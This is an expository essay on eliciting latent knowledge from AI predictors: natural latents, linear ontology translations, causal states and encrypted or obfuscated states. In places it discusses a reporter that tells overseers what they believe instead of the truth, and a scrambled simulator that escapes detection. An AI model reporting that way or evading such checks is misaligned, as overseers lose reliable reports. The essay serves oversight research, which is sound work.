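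Identity has the weakest claim to a guaranteed translation. Suppose the vault holds two indistinguishable diamonds, and overnight a guard takes both out to clean them and puts them back, perhaps in each other's places. Yesterday's footage and today's look the same whether or not the guard swapped the stones. If a swap is as likely as not, each recording leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the stone on the left is the one that was there yesterday, which is the most a yes-or-no question can have. Bob can predict both recordings as well as anyone without keeping track of which stone is which. A predictor that models the guard's hands might still contain the answer, and a tiny scratch on one stone, visible in both recordings, would restore the guarantee.

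### Equal forecasts, shared observations and complete explanations

The theorems require Alice and Bob to give the observations the same probabilities, but people build predictors to get better forecasts than their own. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. A reader of the forum version hoped that rough agreement would be enough, so that even a much more capable system would have to share people's concepts wherever its forecasts were only slightly better. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the theorems are not always robust to such approximation. A version built on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction based on the lengths of computer programs, is robust.

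Rough agreement can fail because of rare events. Two sets of forecasts may be almost identical overall and still differ about an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Even an event that rare adds a whole bit to the average uncertainty if, when it happens, the answer could be any of $2^{1000}$ equally likely things.

If the predictor forecasts perfectly, the argument doesn't need Alice's forecasts. Let $X_1$ be the footage so far and $X_2$ the footage to come, with the planned actions held fixed. The forecast depends on the past only through the predictor's state, so given the state, $X_1$ adds no information about $X_2$. The state therefore mediates between the two, and any fact that can be read from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone must be a function of the state.

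Such facts tend to last. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If one part of the current state almost certainly stays the same over a long stretch while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, the part that lasts is approximately a natural latent between the start and the end. A diamond's presence on its pedestal while the light in the room changes is such a fact, as long as the footage reveals it.

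The agents also have to divide their observations in the same way, because whether a concept is redundant depends on the division. If they cut each frame into left and right halves, the diamond may appear in only one half, and its position is then no longer redundant. In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a reader raised the same difficulty about dogs. No one can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, because the same atom could be part of a cat or an elephant, but each stretch of a video may show the dog clearly.

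Wentworth agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that the dog be recognisable after losing a single atom is too weak, since it stays recognisable after losing far more. He wanted a condition on random samples of, say, 2 per cent of the atoms, but the obvious version fails because one can scramble a message so that any 2 per cent of the pieces recover it while a single piece reveals nothing. Each piece would have to be enormous for this to work, so limiting the size of the pieces might fix the condition, but he had no proof.

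A similar gap exists for answers that observations make likely but don't settle. An earlier version of the theory covered latents that the observations leave partly uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a natural latent of that kind exists, one of the newer kind also exists. They then withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw, and the problem remains open.

Bob's latent must also mediate. This requirement is easy to meet in one respect, because the latent only has to make the observations independent according to Bob's own model. But Bob can meet it just by storing the first observation, and then, as with the hard disk, the translator has to compute the concept from the stored data. A single layer or group of neurons in a network may not mediate at all, so the theorem doesn't show that the concept can be found there.

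Related theories lead to similar conditions. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about how to organise a description of the world into conceptual parts. According to *Condensation and relevance*, it also aims to show that, under further assumptions, agents who agree on a few given variables will share abstract concepts. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* says that, in the ideal case, each latent can be worked out from any single given variable it bears on, which is redundancy again. In machine learning, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identified from data with enough diversity across classes. When the conditions for this fail in general, there can still be guarantees for some of the concepts.

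### Linear translations

A translator may be an arbitrarily complicated function, but *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies a much simpler kind, in which each human feature is a weighted sum of the machine's features. The paper is about how people can supervise AI systems whose behaviour they cannot fully evaluate. It proposes modelling what the evaluator believes the system did and treating her feedback as a judgement of that believed behaviour.

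They describe a person's ontology as a function $\lambda$. For each course of events $\xi$, it gives a list of numbers that record how strongly each of her features is present. A second function, $\epsilon$, gives the strengths that she believes are present when she sees an observation $o$. A machine model has features of its own, with functions $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\epsilon$. A linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ with

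$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{for every } \xi.$$

It is *belief-compatible* if $\Psi(\hat\epsilon(o)) = \epsilon(o)$ also holds for every observation $o$.

The two equations keep what happened separate from what the person thinks happened. Suppose the machine's features are "diamond on the pedestal" and "picture in front of the lens", and the owner's only feature is "the diamond is there". The map $\Psi$ returns the first feature. If a thief takes the diamond and hides the theft with a picture, the machine's features are $(0, 1)$ and the translation gives 0, which is correct. The machine's model of what the owner believes is $(1, 0)$, and its translation gives 1, which is what she believes.

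Requiring the translation to be linear is a real restriction. If the owner's feature is instead "the camera shows a diamond", adding the machine's two numbers gives the right value when there is only a diamond, only a picture or neither. But when a picture is in front of the real diamond, the sum is 2 and the right value is 1. No other weights work, because the diamond-only and picture-only cases each force a weight of 1. A nonlinear function can compute the feature by answering "yes" if either number is 1.

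Lang and Forré connect these translations with a condition they call *covering*. They assume that a person rates a course of events by adding up the strengths of her features, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature. A machine's model covers hers if it can reproduce every pair of ratings that her model allows, one for what happened and one for what she believes happened. They prove that the machine's model covers hers whenever a belief-compatible linear translation exists. The converse also holds if she might like or dislike her features in any combination.

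Covering is useful because her feedback can then reveal what she values without anyone listing her features. This works only if the covering model is also *complete*, meaning that no two different ways of rating events fit the same feedback. In one of their examples, completeness fails because an evaluator rating code never notices a security hole, so a rule that rewards security holes fits her ratings as well as her real values do. If she also rates one piece of code whose hole she does notice, and the model of her beliefs is accurate, the ambiguity disappears.

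Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could supply the features. They point to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as features that people can often interpret, and they treat these autoencoders as linear ontology translations. Their proposal is preliminary and they haven't tested it. Their theorem states what a network's features must be like for a linear translation to exist, but it doesn't imply that a given network has such features.

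### Useful for different reasons

Christiano and colleagues assume that knowing about the diamond helps the predictor forecast, so "diamond" is a useful concept for any predictor they have in mind, however strange the rest of its ontology. But a translation arguably also requires that the concept be useful to the predictor and to people for roughly the same reasons.

There are some grounds to expect that a concept useful to both the human and the machine helps them for similar reasons. The vault contains one diamond, and both are keeping track of it. If the concept helped them for fundamentally different reasons, it would be hard to say in what sense it was the same concept.

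But two methods can track the same thing by relying on quite different regularities. Suppose two people want to know where the footballer Lionel Messi is. One has hidden a GPS device on him. Her method works because he is a lasting object that moves continuously, so his position at one moment narrows down his position at the next. The other searches the internet, and his method works because the internet is full of facts about Messi's tournaments and private life.

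On this argument, if the reasons differ, there may be a natural way to pick out "diamond" inside the predictor but no natural way to define the faithful translator, which would make it impossible to elicit the predictor's knowledge. That seems too strong as a claim about whether a translator exists, because the theorem on natural latents does not require shared reasons. Suppose the two observations are the signal from the device and the day's news coverage, and each reveals which city Messi is in. Any model that fully explains how the signal and the news are related must then contain the city. The theorem does not guarantee the same for his position on the street, which only the device reveals. It also does not apply if each tracker forecasts only their own source, because the trackers then have no pair of observations in common.

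A predictor might also never use a concept that would help it. For example, it might model the vault atom by atom without grouping the atoms into stable clumps. A translator could do the grouping itself, but nothing about why the predictor computes what it does would show which clumps people care about.

Different reasons do matter when something goes wrong. If Messi leaves the device in his hotel room and goes to a match, the GPS method places him at the hotel and the internet method places him at the stadium. Someone who had matched the two methods over many ordinary days would have learned to translate "where the device is" as "where Messi is", and nothing in those days would have shown the mistake.

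## The case that a good predictor can lack the answer altogether

The theorem on natural latents covers facts that someone could read from the past footage alone and also from the future footage alone. Many facts appear in the past footage and never matter again. A predictor can drop such a fact and still forecast as well as any predictor could, which leaves a reporter with nothing to translate. The footage-only vault predictor lost track of a theft that no camera could detect, but a predictor can also lose track of events in full view of the camera.

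### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out how little a perfect predictor has to remember. They consider a process that emits one symbol after another, as a camera emits frames, and treat a predictor as a way of sorting all possible pasts into groups. The group is the predictor's state, and every past in a group gets the same forecast. The *causal states* of a process are the groups that result from putting two pasts together exactly when the same futures follow them with the same probabilities:

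$$\epsilon(x) = \{\,x' : P(\text{future} \mid x') = P(\text{future} \mid x)\ \text{for every future}\,\}.$$

"Causal" here refers only to which events follow which, and how often. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) still uses the same rule for sorting pasts.

Causal states forecast as well as the complete past does, and no perfect predictor can group pasts more coarsely. If a state combined pasts with different forecasts, the predictor would have to use a mixture of those forecasts, which is more uncertain than the separate forecasts are on average. A perfect predictor may split pasts that have the same forecast, but the extra states take up memory without improving the forecasts.

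Shalizi and Crutchfield measure memory by the entropy of the state,

$$C = -\sum_\sigma p(\sigma)\log_2 p(\sigma),$$

which is roughly the number of bits it takes, on average, to record which state the process is in. They prove that no perfect predictor has a smaller $C$ than the causal states. Any perfect predictor with the same $C$ sorts the pasts in the same way, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability. The proofs assume an endless stream of discrete symbols whose statistics don't change over time.

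A perfect predictor with the smallest possible memory therefore does not distinguish between pasts that give the same forecast. Its memory states, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call causal states, record "every difference (about the past) that makes a difference (to the future)". They record no other differences, even ones that matter to the person asking.

### Two marbles in two boxes

Suppose a camera films a woman taking marble A from a red cup and marble B from a blue cup. She puts one in the left box and the other in the right box, closes the lids and takes the cups away. The marbles look identical, and across many such recordings A goes into the left box half the time. Later frames show closed boxes, or open boxes with a marble in each, and the probabilities of these frames don't depend on which marble went where.

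Let $x_1$ be the past in which A went left and $x_2$ the past in which B went left. The same futures follow both with the same probabilities, so both lead to the same causal state $\sigma$. A reporter that reads only the state must give the same answer in both cases, and any definite answer is wrong in one of them. The best it can do is report

$$P(\text{A is on the left} \mid \sigma) = \tfrac12,$$

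which leaves a full bit of uncertainty.

The predictor has made no mistake, and the question has a right answer, since the woman put A in one of the boxes and the recording shows which. In the vault with two swapped diamonds, by contrast, neither day's footage was enough to tell which stone was which. This case also reverses the usual ranking of reporters. A human simulator with access to the recording would answer correctly, because a person who watched it would know, while a faithful translator that reads $\sigma$ can only give 50/50 odds.

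Later footage cannot recover the answer. Suppose that after some further frame $y$, a later sequence $z$ were more likely if the past was $x_1$ than if it was $x_2$, or the reverse. Then the longer future, $y$ followed by $z$, would already have had different probabilities after $x_1$ and after $x_2$, so the two pasts would not have shared a state. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove this as a lemma, and it follows that a causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state.

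Forgetting which of two marbles is in which box saves a predictor one bit. If the woman puts 100 identical marbles into 100 boxes, one in each, there are $100!$ possible arrangements, and remembering which one she chose takes about 525 bits. The smallest perfect predictor stores none of those bits.

### A scratch that shows once in a hundred recordings

Few real objects are exactly alike. Suppose marble A has a hairline scratch, and in 1 recording out of 100 the light catches it after the boxes are open. The two pasts now lead to slightly different forecasts, so a perfect predictor has to distinguish them. An imperfect predictor might still treat them as the same, and we can calculate how much worse its predictions would be.

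| What the later frames show | Forecast if the predictor remembers that A went left | Forecast if it has merged the two pasts |
|---|---|---|
| A scratch in the left box | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| A scratch in the right box | 0 | 0.005 |
| No scratch | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training commonly scores forecasts by log loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. In 99 recordings out of 100, no scratch appears and both predictors gave that outcome the same probability. In the remaining one, the merged predictor gave the outcome half the probability it should have, which costs it

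$$\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.005} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The average increase in prediction loss is therefore $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ bits per recording. In general, if a fact is equally likely to be true or false beforehand and the footage reveals it in a fraction $q$ of cases, forgetting it increases the loss by an average of $q$ bits per case.

Suppose another one-bit fact, such as whether the room's lamp is on, determines which of two equally likely outcomes the next frames show in every recording. Remembering it reduces the prediction loss by one bit per recording, a hundred times as much as remembering the marbles does. If the network has room for only one of the two facts, training should favour the lamp.

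More data can lead a network to track the marbles, because it learns how to track them once and uses that in every recording. If a learner minimises the length of its own description plus its total loss, and tracking the marbles adds 5,000 bits to the description but saves 0.01 bits of loss per recording, the total saving exceeds the added length after 500,000 recordings. A small network that drops the marbles might keep them if it were larger and trained for longer, since a saving of 0.01 bits still gives training a weak incentive to track them.

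Log loss doesn't measure how much a fact matters to people. If we replace the marbles with two identical-looking pills, one of them poisoned, and every recording ends before anyone swallows a pill, then it matters a great deal which pill is in the left box, but the predictor can forget this without increasing its loss. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that causal states are optimal only for forecasts of every length. If two pasts give the same forecast for the next $L$ symbols and different forecasts only after that, a predictor that looks just $L$ symbols ahead can merge them and use less memory.

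Importance can affect a forecast indirectly, because people remember and talk about things they care about. If the woman later says on camera "the poisoned one is on the left", a predictor has to track which pill she believes is poisoned in order to forecast her words. If she has mixed the pills up, the predictor will still forecast her remark correctly, and a reporter that relies on that predictor will repeat her mistake. So the facts that people care about most tend to leave traces in footage with people in it, but those traces reflect what people think happened.

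### Tests and actions

In the early 2000s, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh developed a related idea, the *predictive state representation*, for systems in which someone can act. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes the key idea as representing a system's state by predictions about the observable outcomes of experiments on it. Each experiment, or *test*, is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if one takes those actions.

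*Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) explains that if the predictions for some *core* set of tests are enough to work out the predictions for all the others, a predictor can remember those few numbers instead of the history. This predictive state contains no hidden variables. The usual alternative is a *hidden Markov model*, in which a process moves at random among hidden states and emits symbols as it goes, and the predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. Singh and colleagues show that predictive state representations are more general than hidden Markov models.

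For the unscratched marbles, every test has the same predicted probability after either past. For example, "open the left box and see a plain marble" has probability 1 in both cases. The state doesn't record which marble is which, because no experiment's outcome depends on it.

A predictor can need to keep the answer if it must also forecast the results of actions. Suppose that A has its scratch again and that someone can shine a lamp into a box, which always shows the scratch if it is there. The test "light the left box and see a scratch" has probability 1 if A went left and 0 if B did. A state that covers this test must distinguish the two pasts even if nobody ever uses the lamp, because it must predict what would happen if someone did. The more experiments a predictor must be able to forecast, the fewer facts it can leave out, which should encourage anyone who hopes for a translator. This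 applies to a vault predictor that takes planned actions as input.

A trained network, however, is scored only on the actions that occur in training. If people use the lamp in 1 recording out of 100, forgetting the marbles again adds 0.01 bits to the average loss, and if they never use it, forgetting adds nothing. A worst-case standard gives far more protection to a fact that some rare action would reveal. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an approximate rule that merges two histories if their predictions differ by at most some tolerance on every core test. Without the lamp, the predictions about the scratch differ by 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.01 merges the two histories. With the lamp, the predictions differ by 1 on a single test, so any tolerance below 1 keeps the histories separate, however rarely anyone switches the lamp on.

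### States that are not beliefs about anything hidden

In a Bayes net or a hidden Markov model, a predictor's state is a list of probabilities, such as 70 per cent that the diamond is on the pedestal and 30 per cent that it is gone. A translator could look for the right entry in the list. But some processes have no finite list of this kind, so even a state that contains what a forecast needs may take another form.

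Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained small networks to predict the next symbol in sequences from such processes. Their general model keeps a short row of numbers $\eta$ and has one matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each symbol $x$. The probability of a sequence is

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \eta\, T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}\,\mathbf 1,$$

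where $\mathbf 1$ is a fixed column of numbers. After each symbol, one multiplies the row by that symbol's matrix and rescales it. In a hidden Markov model the row holds the probabilities of the hidden states. In the general model the numbers may have no such meaning, and all that matters is that the probabilities of sequences come out right.

One of their processes, the Bloch Walk, emits four symbols. The mathematics of a single quantum bit generates it, although the symbols are ordinary data and the networks run on ordinary computers. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates it. Its state is a point $(x, z)$ in a disc of radius one. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, the probabilities of the next symbol are

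$$P(0),\,P(1) = \tfrac14(1 \pm 0.275\,z), \qquad P(2),\,P(3) = \tfrac14(1 \pm 0.275\,x).$$

A predictor that has received no symbols starts at the centre, where each symbol has probability 0.25. A 0 moves the point to $z = 0.275$, which raises the probability of another 0 to about 0.269.

The corners of a triangle can stand for three hidden states, and each point inside is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way. A disc has no corners, and its centre is an equal mixture of the top and bottom points and also of the leftmost and rightmost points. Answering "which hidden state is it probably in?" therefore requires first choosing one of the possible mixtures, and the state gives no basis for that choice.

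Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, and several older recurrent designs. For each design, they found a single map, made of weighted sums and constants, from the network's internal activity to the positions that the theory predicts. The angles between pairs of states in the mapped activity matched those in the theory with an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the Bloch Walk and another process that even a finite quantum system cannot generate, they also tried approximations with finitely many ordinary hidden states, and $R^2$ fell to between 0.36 and 0.56. Networks with random weights fitted poorly, so the pattern came from training.

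This is good evidence that a network trained only to forecast can use a state that is not a set of probabilities over hidden things. But the processes are tiny, and Riechers and colleagues chose them because they have this property. They expect large commercial models to use similar compression, but the experiments don't test this. They also note that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states always exists, so the claim is only about models with finitely many hidden states.

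An unfamiliar state can still contain the answer to any question about future symbols. The formula above computes that answer as a weighted sum of the entries in the row of numbers, so a translator exists for all such questions. But the state may not contain the answer to a question about the mechanism that produces the symbols. Riechers and colleagues remark that many different models can generate exactly the same sequences, and that a network is trained only on the sequences. Suppose that one laboratory produces the Bloch Walk with a real quantum bit and another with a program that stores $x$ and $z$. Networks trained on the two streams learn from the same statistics, so the question "is there a quantum bit in the room?" can have different answers for the same state.

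### Summing out

A predictor can also get the right forecast without ever settling what happened. For the marbles, let $m$ stand for the arrangement. The probability of a future frame is a sum over the possible arrangements,

$$P(\text{frame}) = \sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{frame} \mid m).$$

Statisticians call this summing out $m$. If every arrangement gives the frame the same probability, the sum equals that probability. With 100 identical marbles, the sum has $100!$ equal terms, and a network can learn their total without computing any of them.

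Hidden Markov models show how much work a predictor saves by adding up possible histories instead of listing them. A process with three hidden states can take 177,147 routes through them while it emits ten symbols. Multiplying a row of three numbers by ten matrices adds up all the routes in 90 multiplications. The resulting row gives the probability of each hidden state now, but not the probability of each state five steps ago, because the calculation added those possibilities together.

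Summing out can lose more than the answer. It can lose how uncertain the answer is. Suppose the camera later films only the left box, for a single frame. In one case, the woman placed the marbles under a cloth, and the light is bright enough to catch the scratch on A in 1 frame out of 100. In another, she openly put A on the left, and the light is dimmer and catches the scratch in 1 frame out of 200. The probability of a scratch in the frame is

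$$\tfrac12 \times 0.01 = 0.005 \quad\text{in the first case and}\quad 1 \times 0.005 = 0.005 \quad\text{in the second.}$$

The forecasts are identical, so a reporter that reads a state containing only the forecast can't determine whether A is certainly on the left or has a 50% chance of being there.

The SmartVault predictor in the 2021 report does not have this problem, because Christiano and colleagues assume that it computes a joint probability distribution over all its nodes before it produces any footage. A translator can then read the probabilities for each node. A real network trained on footage has to get the sum right, but its training doesn't require it to compute the terms. If it does compute them at some point, they are part of its internal state, and a reporter with access to that state can use them. The answer is missing only if the network learned a shortcut that never separates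 the possibilities.

The loss would matter because people often want to know which of several histories produced the footage. Christiano and colleagues say that when a predicted future shows people who look safe, they care most about the causal history behind the picture. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people might be actors. Because these histories produce the same footage, a model can predict the footage without distinguishing between them.

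They also give a reason to think such cases differ from the marbles. A faked scene can look like almost anything, and it looks normal only because somebody works to make it so. That work can fail, as when the fake screen in front of the vault's camera rips. The faked scene and the real one therefore have at least slightly different forecasts, and a perfect predictor has to keep them apart. Two marbles in the wrong boxes need no upkeep. A predictor is therefore least likely to merge the real and altered cases when someone must keep an elaborate deception going, and most likely to merge them after a finished act, such as a swap of identical things. A perfect picture that never needed attention would be like the marbles.

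### A best model without the familiar nodes

Christiano and colleagues describe a more sweeping loss, in which the best model of the world leaves out whole concepts. They raise it when asking whether people could catch up with a machine by adopting a better model themselves. Under *imitative generalization*, one considers many possible changes to a person's picture of the world, learns how people would forecast after making each change, and picks the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. The hope is that the change adds something, such as an account of how transistors behave, and leaves the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. People could then use the improved model to label difficult cases correctly.

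In the worst case, the model that forecasts best has no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People using it could predict the camera's footage very well, but it isn't clear how they could use it to label anything except the footage. Christiano and colleagues add in a note that the model might keep the old nodes but change their meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

In the marble example, suppose a model has a node called "where marble A is", and no later frame depends on which marble is which. The model could let "marble A" come to mean "the marble in the left box" without predicting any worse. Its answer to "where is A?" would then always be "on the left", which would be right half the time and would seem to reflect knowledge of where A is.

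A best model without familiar nodes is hard to picture. Christiano and colleagues suggest that it might instead contain rules about how to think that are bound up with particular beliefs, or a mass of correlations that captures real regularities without arranging them in levels. They point out that large language models already contain some structures people recognise and a great deal that they don't. They think these models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to identify, but consider it equally possible that some of the models' reasoning is alien and has no short explanation.

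A missing node is weaker evidence against a translator than it seems, though. The vault predictor that stores what is at each position has no node for "where the diamond is", yet it has a translator. A best model may leave out a concept because other quantities already determine it, in which case a translator exists. It may also leave out a concept that has no effect on the forecast, and then it may have lost the answer as it lost the marbles. Christiano and colleagues do not specify which of these happens in their worst case.

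The second case also lacks one of the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list, because which of two identical marbles is on the left doesn't affect the loss. With the scratch, it does affect the loss, by 0.01 bits, but a network that has dropped this fact lacks another sign, because no feature of its computation is correlated with the answer. Christiano and colleagues don't treat the signs as requirements, so a missing sign doesn't prove that a network lacks the answer. For identical marbles, the proof is that the smallest perfect predictor is in the same state whichever way the marbles went.

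### What real networks keep anyway

The main reply to all this is that real networks are not the smallest possible predictors. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the states of any perfect predictor are subdivisions of the causal states, ignoring pasts with zero probability. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as "really a disguised version of the causal states". A perfect predictor must therefore keep all the information in the causal state, but it can also remember more. Remembering which marble went left doesn't make its forecasts any worse, and ordinary training puts no strong pressure on it to forget.

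Transformers make the reply concrete. When a transformer predicts the next symbol, it can use the earlier symbols in its input, including those that recorded where the marbles went. The existence test then succeeds as trivially as it did for the hard disk, and the reporter has to compute the answer itself. That is easy for marbles, since it only needs the right frames.

The experiments with the Bloch Walk don't settle how much information networks keep. Riechers and colleagues showed that the predictive state is present in the network's activity, but the activity could also contain much else, such as the identity of recent symbols. To find out whether a network had lost the information about the marbles, one would have to try to read their positions from its activity and compare the result with what one can read from the input alone.

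Accuracy alone therefore can't guarantee a translator for every question. A perfect predictor's state always determines the causal state, so it contains the answer to any question settled by the probabilities of future frames. If a question depends on anything else, some equally accurate predictor lacks the answer, and finding out whether a given network has it requires examining the network, however well it forecasts.

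A transformer also reads only a limited window of its input, and a long enough recording pushes the frames with the red and blue cups out of that window. After that, the network retains the answer only if its computation on later frames carried it forward. Carrying it forward would not reduce the training loss for identical marbles, and would reduce it by 0.01 bits for marbles with a scratch.

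## The case that a translator exists but cannot be found or written down

Suppose situations with different right answers do always leave the network in different states. Then some function from states to right answers exists, but it may be of no use to the vault's owner. It may be too long to write out, or short but impossible to find by any feasible search. Even if someone gave it to her, she might have no way to tell it from a wrong one.

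### A dictionary that grows with the predictor

Christiano and colleagues encountered the problem of length while looking for a way to make training produce the translator. A translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the vault. The translator ought therefore to be the shorter program, and a penalty on long reporters ought to favour it.

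This stops working once the predictor is large enough. The human simulator's length depends only on what people believe, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator's definitions may get longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translator must define a person as an arrangement of rigid bodies. If the predictor works with molecules, the translator must also define those bodies in terms of molecules, and atoms or fields would require further definitions. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on the total length. At some predictor size, the translator becomes longer than the human simulator, even if it answers only this one question.

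They concede that the example isn't realistic and that the layers can't go on forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. The lower layers should also add little to the translator's length. One definition of an atom in terms of fields serves for every atom in the room, so it adds the same length however many people are in it. A very long translator is more plausible where the predictor's quantities don't nest neatly inside ours. Christiano and colleagues think translation may already be complex for existing deep networks, given how complicated their inner workings appear.

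The translator could even be longer than the predictor. A few short rules can govern an enormous number of parts, as the laws of physics do for atoms. The rules of the Game of Life fit in three lines, but describing the pattern of cells in one large object may take thousands. In such cases, they warn, a reporter can easily make up the structure that researchers are looking for. A reporter longer than the predictor could contain its own complete account of the vault and link that account to the predictor's states by arbitrary rules. Its answers would sound sensible, but the predictor would have contributed almost nothing to them.

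A predictor for real rooms probably can't be that short. Besides the laws of atoms, it has to contain information about which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, including everything it has learned about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this removes the difficulty, but they don't regard the question as settled.

### What counting can prove

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, a paper on whether language models use distinctions that people have no concepts for, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument about length. They treat a yes-or-no property of a network's state as the set of states that have the property. A network with $N$ possible states therefore has $2^N$ such properties, since each state can be in the set or out of it.

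Even a tiny network has far more properties than short descriptions. Twenty units that can each be on or off have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ states between them, and so $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ yes-or-no properties. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of plain text. The share of properties that have such a description is below

$$\frac{2^{1000}}{2^{1{,}048{,}576}} = 2^{-1{,}047{,}576}.$$

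Allowing descriptions of up to a million bits barely helps, because the share is still below $2^{-48{,}576}$.

Each of these properties has some description, because one can list its answer for each of the 1,048,576 states in 128 kilobytes. But with 300 units there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write the list down. Pierucci and colleagues also give an idealised version with infinitely many states, in which some properties have no finite description. They note that real networks store numbers to a limited precision, so every property has a finite description, though some of these descriptions are very long.

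The calculation shows that almost all properties are too long to describe, but it doesn't show that human concepts are among them. Almost all strings of a million letters are gibberish, and that is no reason to expect a novel to be. "Unit 7 is on" and "more than ten units are on" are properties of the same small network, and each takes only a few words to describe. Pierucci and colleagues likewise caution that most properties are arbitrary ways of grouping the states, and that which ones a trained network represents is an empirical question.

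There is also a limit on how long the shortest translator can be. Suppose that one program lists the situations we care about, a second computes the predictor's state $s(w)$ in each of them, and a third computes the right answer $a(w)$. A translator can then run through the list until it reaches a situation whose state matches the one it was given, and return the right answer for that situation. If the existence test holds, this always works. Writing $\ell$ for the length of the shortest program that does a job,

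$$\ell(f) \le \ell(\text{list}) + \ell(s) + \ell(a) + c,$$

where $c$ covers the few instructions that compare states and return the answer.

A translator can therefore be much longer than the predictor only if the list of situations or the rule for right answers is long. For the question about people in the room, $\ell(a)$ is the length of a program that takes a full physical description of the room and counts the people. This returns us to the argument about layers, and counting properties adds nothing to it. A short translator of this kind would also be too slow to use. If situations differ in 300 yes-or-no details, it may have to try $2^{300}$ situations before it answers.

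### An encrypted state

Someone who cannot write a translator by hand might have a computer search for one. Christiano and colleagues describe how this might work for a predictor that reasons about quarks. A person could say that a diamond is some configuration of quarks, unknown to her, that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. The computer would then search for a function of quark configurations that fits those facts. If a few facts are enough to single out diamonds, she can test the result against everything else she knows about them. The main difficulty is describing a family of functions that contains the translator and excludes the human simulator, and they aren't sure such a family exists.

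Longer translators take more evidence to single out. In the worst case, a yes-or-no label from a person rules out only half of the remaining candidates, so it takes at least $n$ labels to be sure of finding one translator among $2^n$. If the candidates are all the programs of a billion bits, that means at least a billion labels, unless something other than the labels also rules out candidates.

But a short translator may be just as hard to find. A predictor could work out where the diamond is and then encrypt its whole internal state with a 128-bit key. Different positions still give different encrypted states, so a translator exists. It is also short, since it needs only the decryption rule, the 128-bit key and a translator for the unencrypted state. But there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys, and a machine that tried $10^{18}$ every second would need about ten trillion years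 to try them all.

The encryption example fails as it stands, because the predictor has to output ordinary footage. Some later part of the network must turn the encrypted state into a picture, so the key must be somewhere in the network. The engineers have the network and can run the same decryption steps, so the encryption protects the state only from someone who has the state but not the network.

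The objection is weaker than it looks, though, because the later layers need to make only the footage readable. Suppose the predictor encrypts the coming footage and the diamond's position separately, and the later layers contain only the key to the footage. The position then never appears unencrypted. But it also plays no part in the forecast, so training would not favor encoding it, and the predictor lacks one of the signs of knowledge.

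The case is harder when a position does affect the forecast, for example because a fake screen will later rip. The later layers must then use the position, but they might do so without ever representing it in a readable form. Cryptographers study *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves exactly as before while its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a competition for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), many people consider it plausible that a program could be obfuscated so strongly that no one could adapt it to another use except by running it as it is.

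The Center raised obfuscation as an objection to proposals for detecting a human simulator by testing how easily one can convert it into a model of human behaviour. A scrambled simulator would escape detection, because unscrambling it can take much more work than learning to predict people from scratch. The same scrambling would work on a predictor. The diamond's position could then shape every forecast, and an engineer with all the weights might still be unable to pick it out.

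Training a network to forecast well doesn't reward it for scrambling its state, because scrambling uses computation without improving any frame. The encrypted state is therefore a limiting case. It proves that a translator can exist and still be infeasible to find, but it doesn't show how hard the search will be for a real network.

A more ordinary difficulty comes from predictors that build new models as they run. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that works out what kinds of objects a scene contains and then trains a small special-purpose model to simulate them quickly. The small model has its own quantities, which may differ from scene to scene, so no fixed dictionary would cover them. Although nothing in the network is secret, the translator would have to work out how to read a new model every time someone asked a question, which is a small version of the original research problem.

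### Would we know it if we had it?

The comparison with receiving the code of our own simulated universe, along with its renderer and enough computing power to run it, is meant to show that people could recognize the right translator if a search produced a handful of candidates that included it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that once someone found the true match, our understanding might "click into place".

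A researcher who suspects that some block of numbers represents the chair in her office can pause the simulation, change the numbers, run it again and watch whether the simulated chair moves. If her guess was wrong, she would soon find out.

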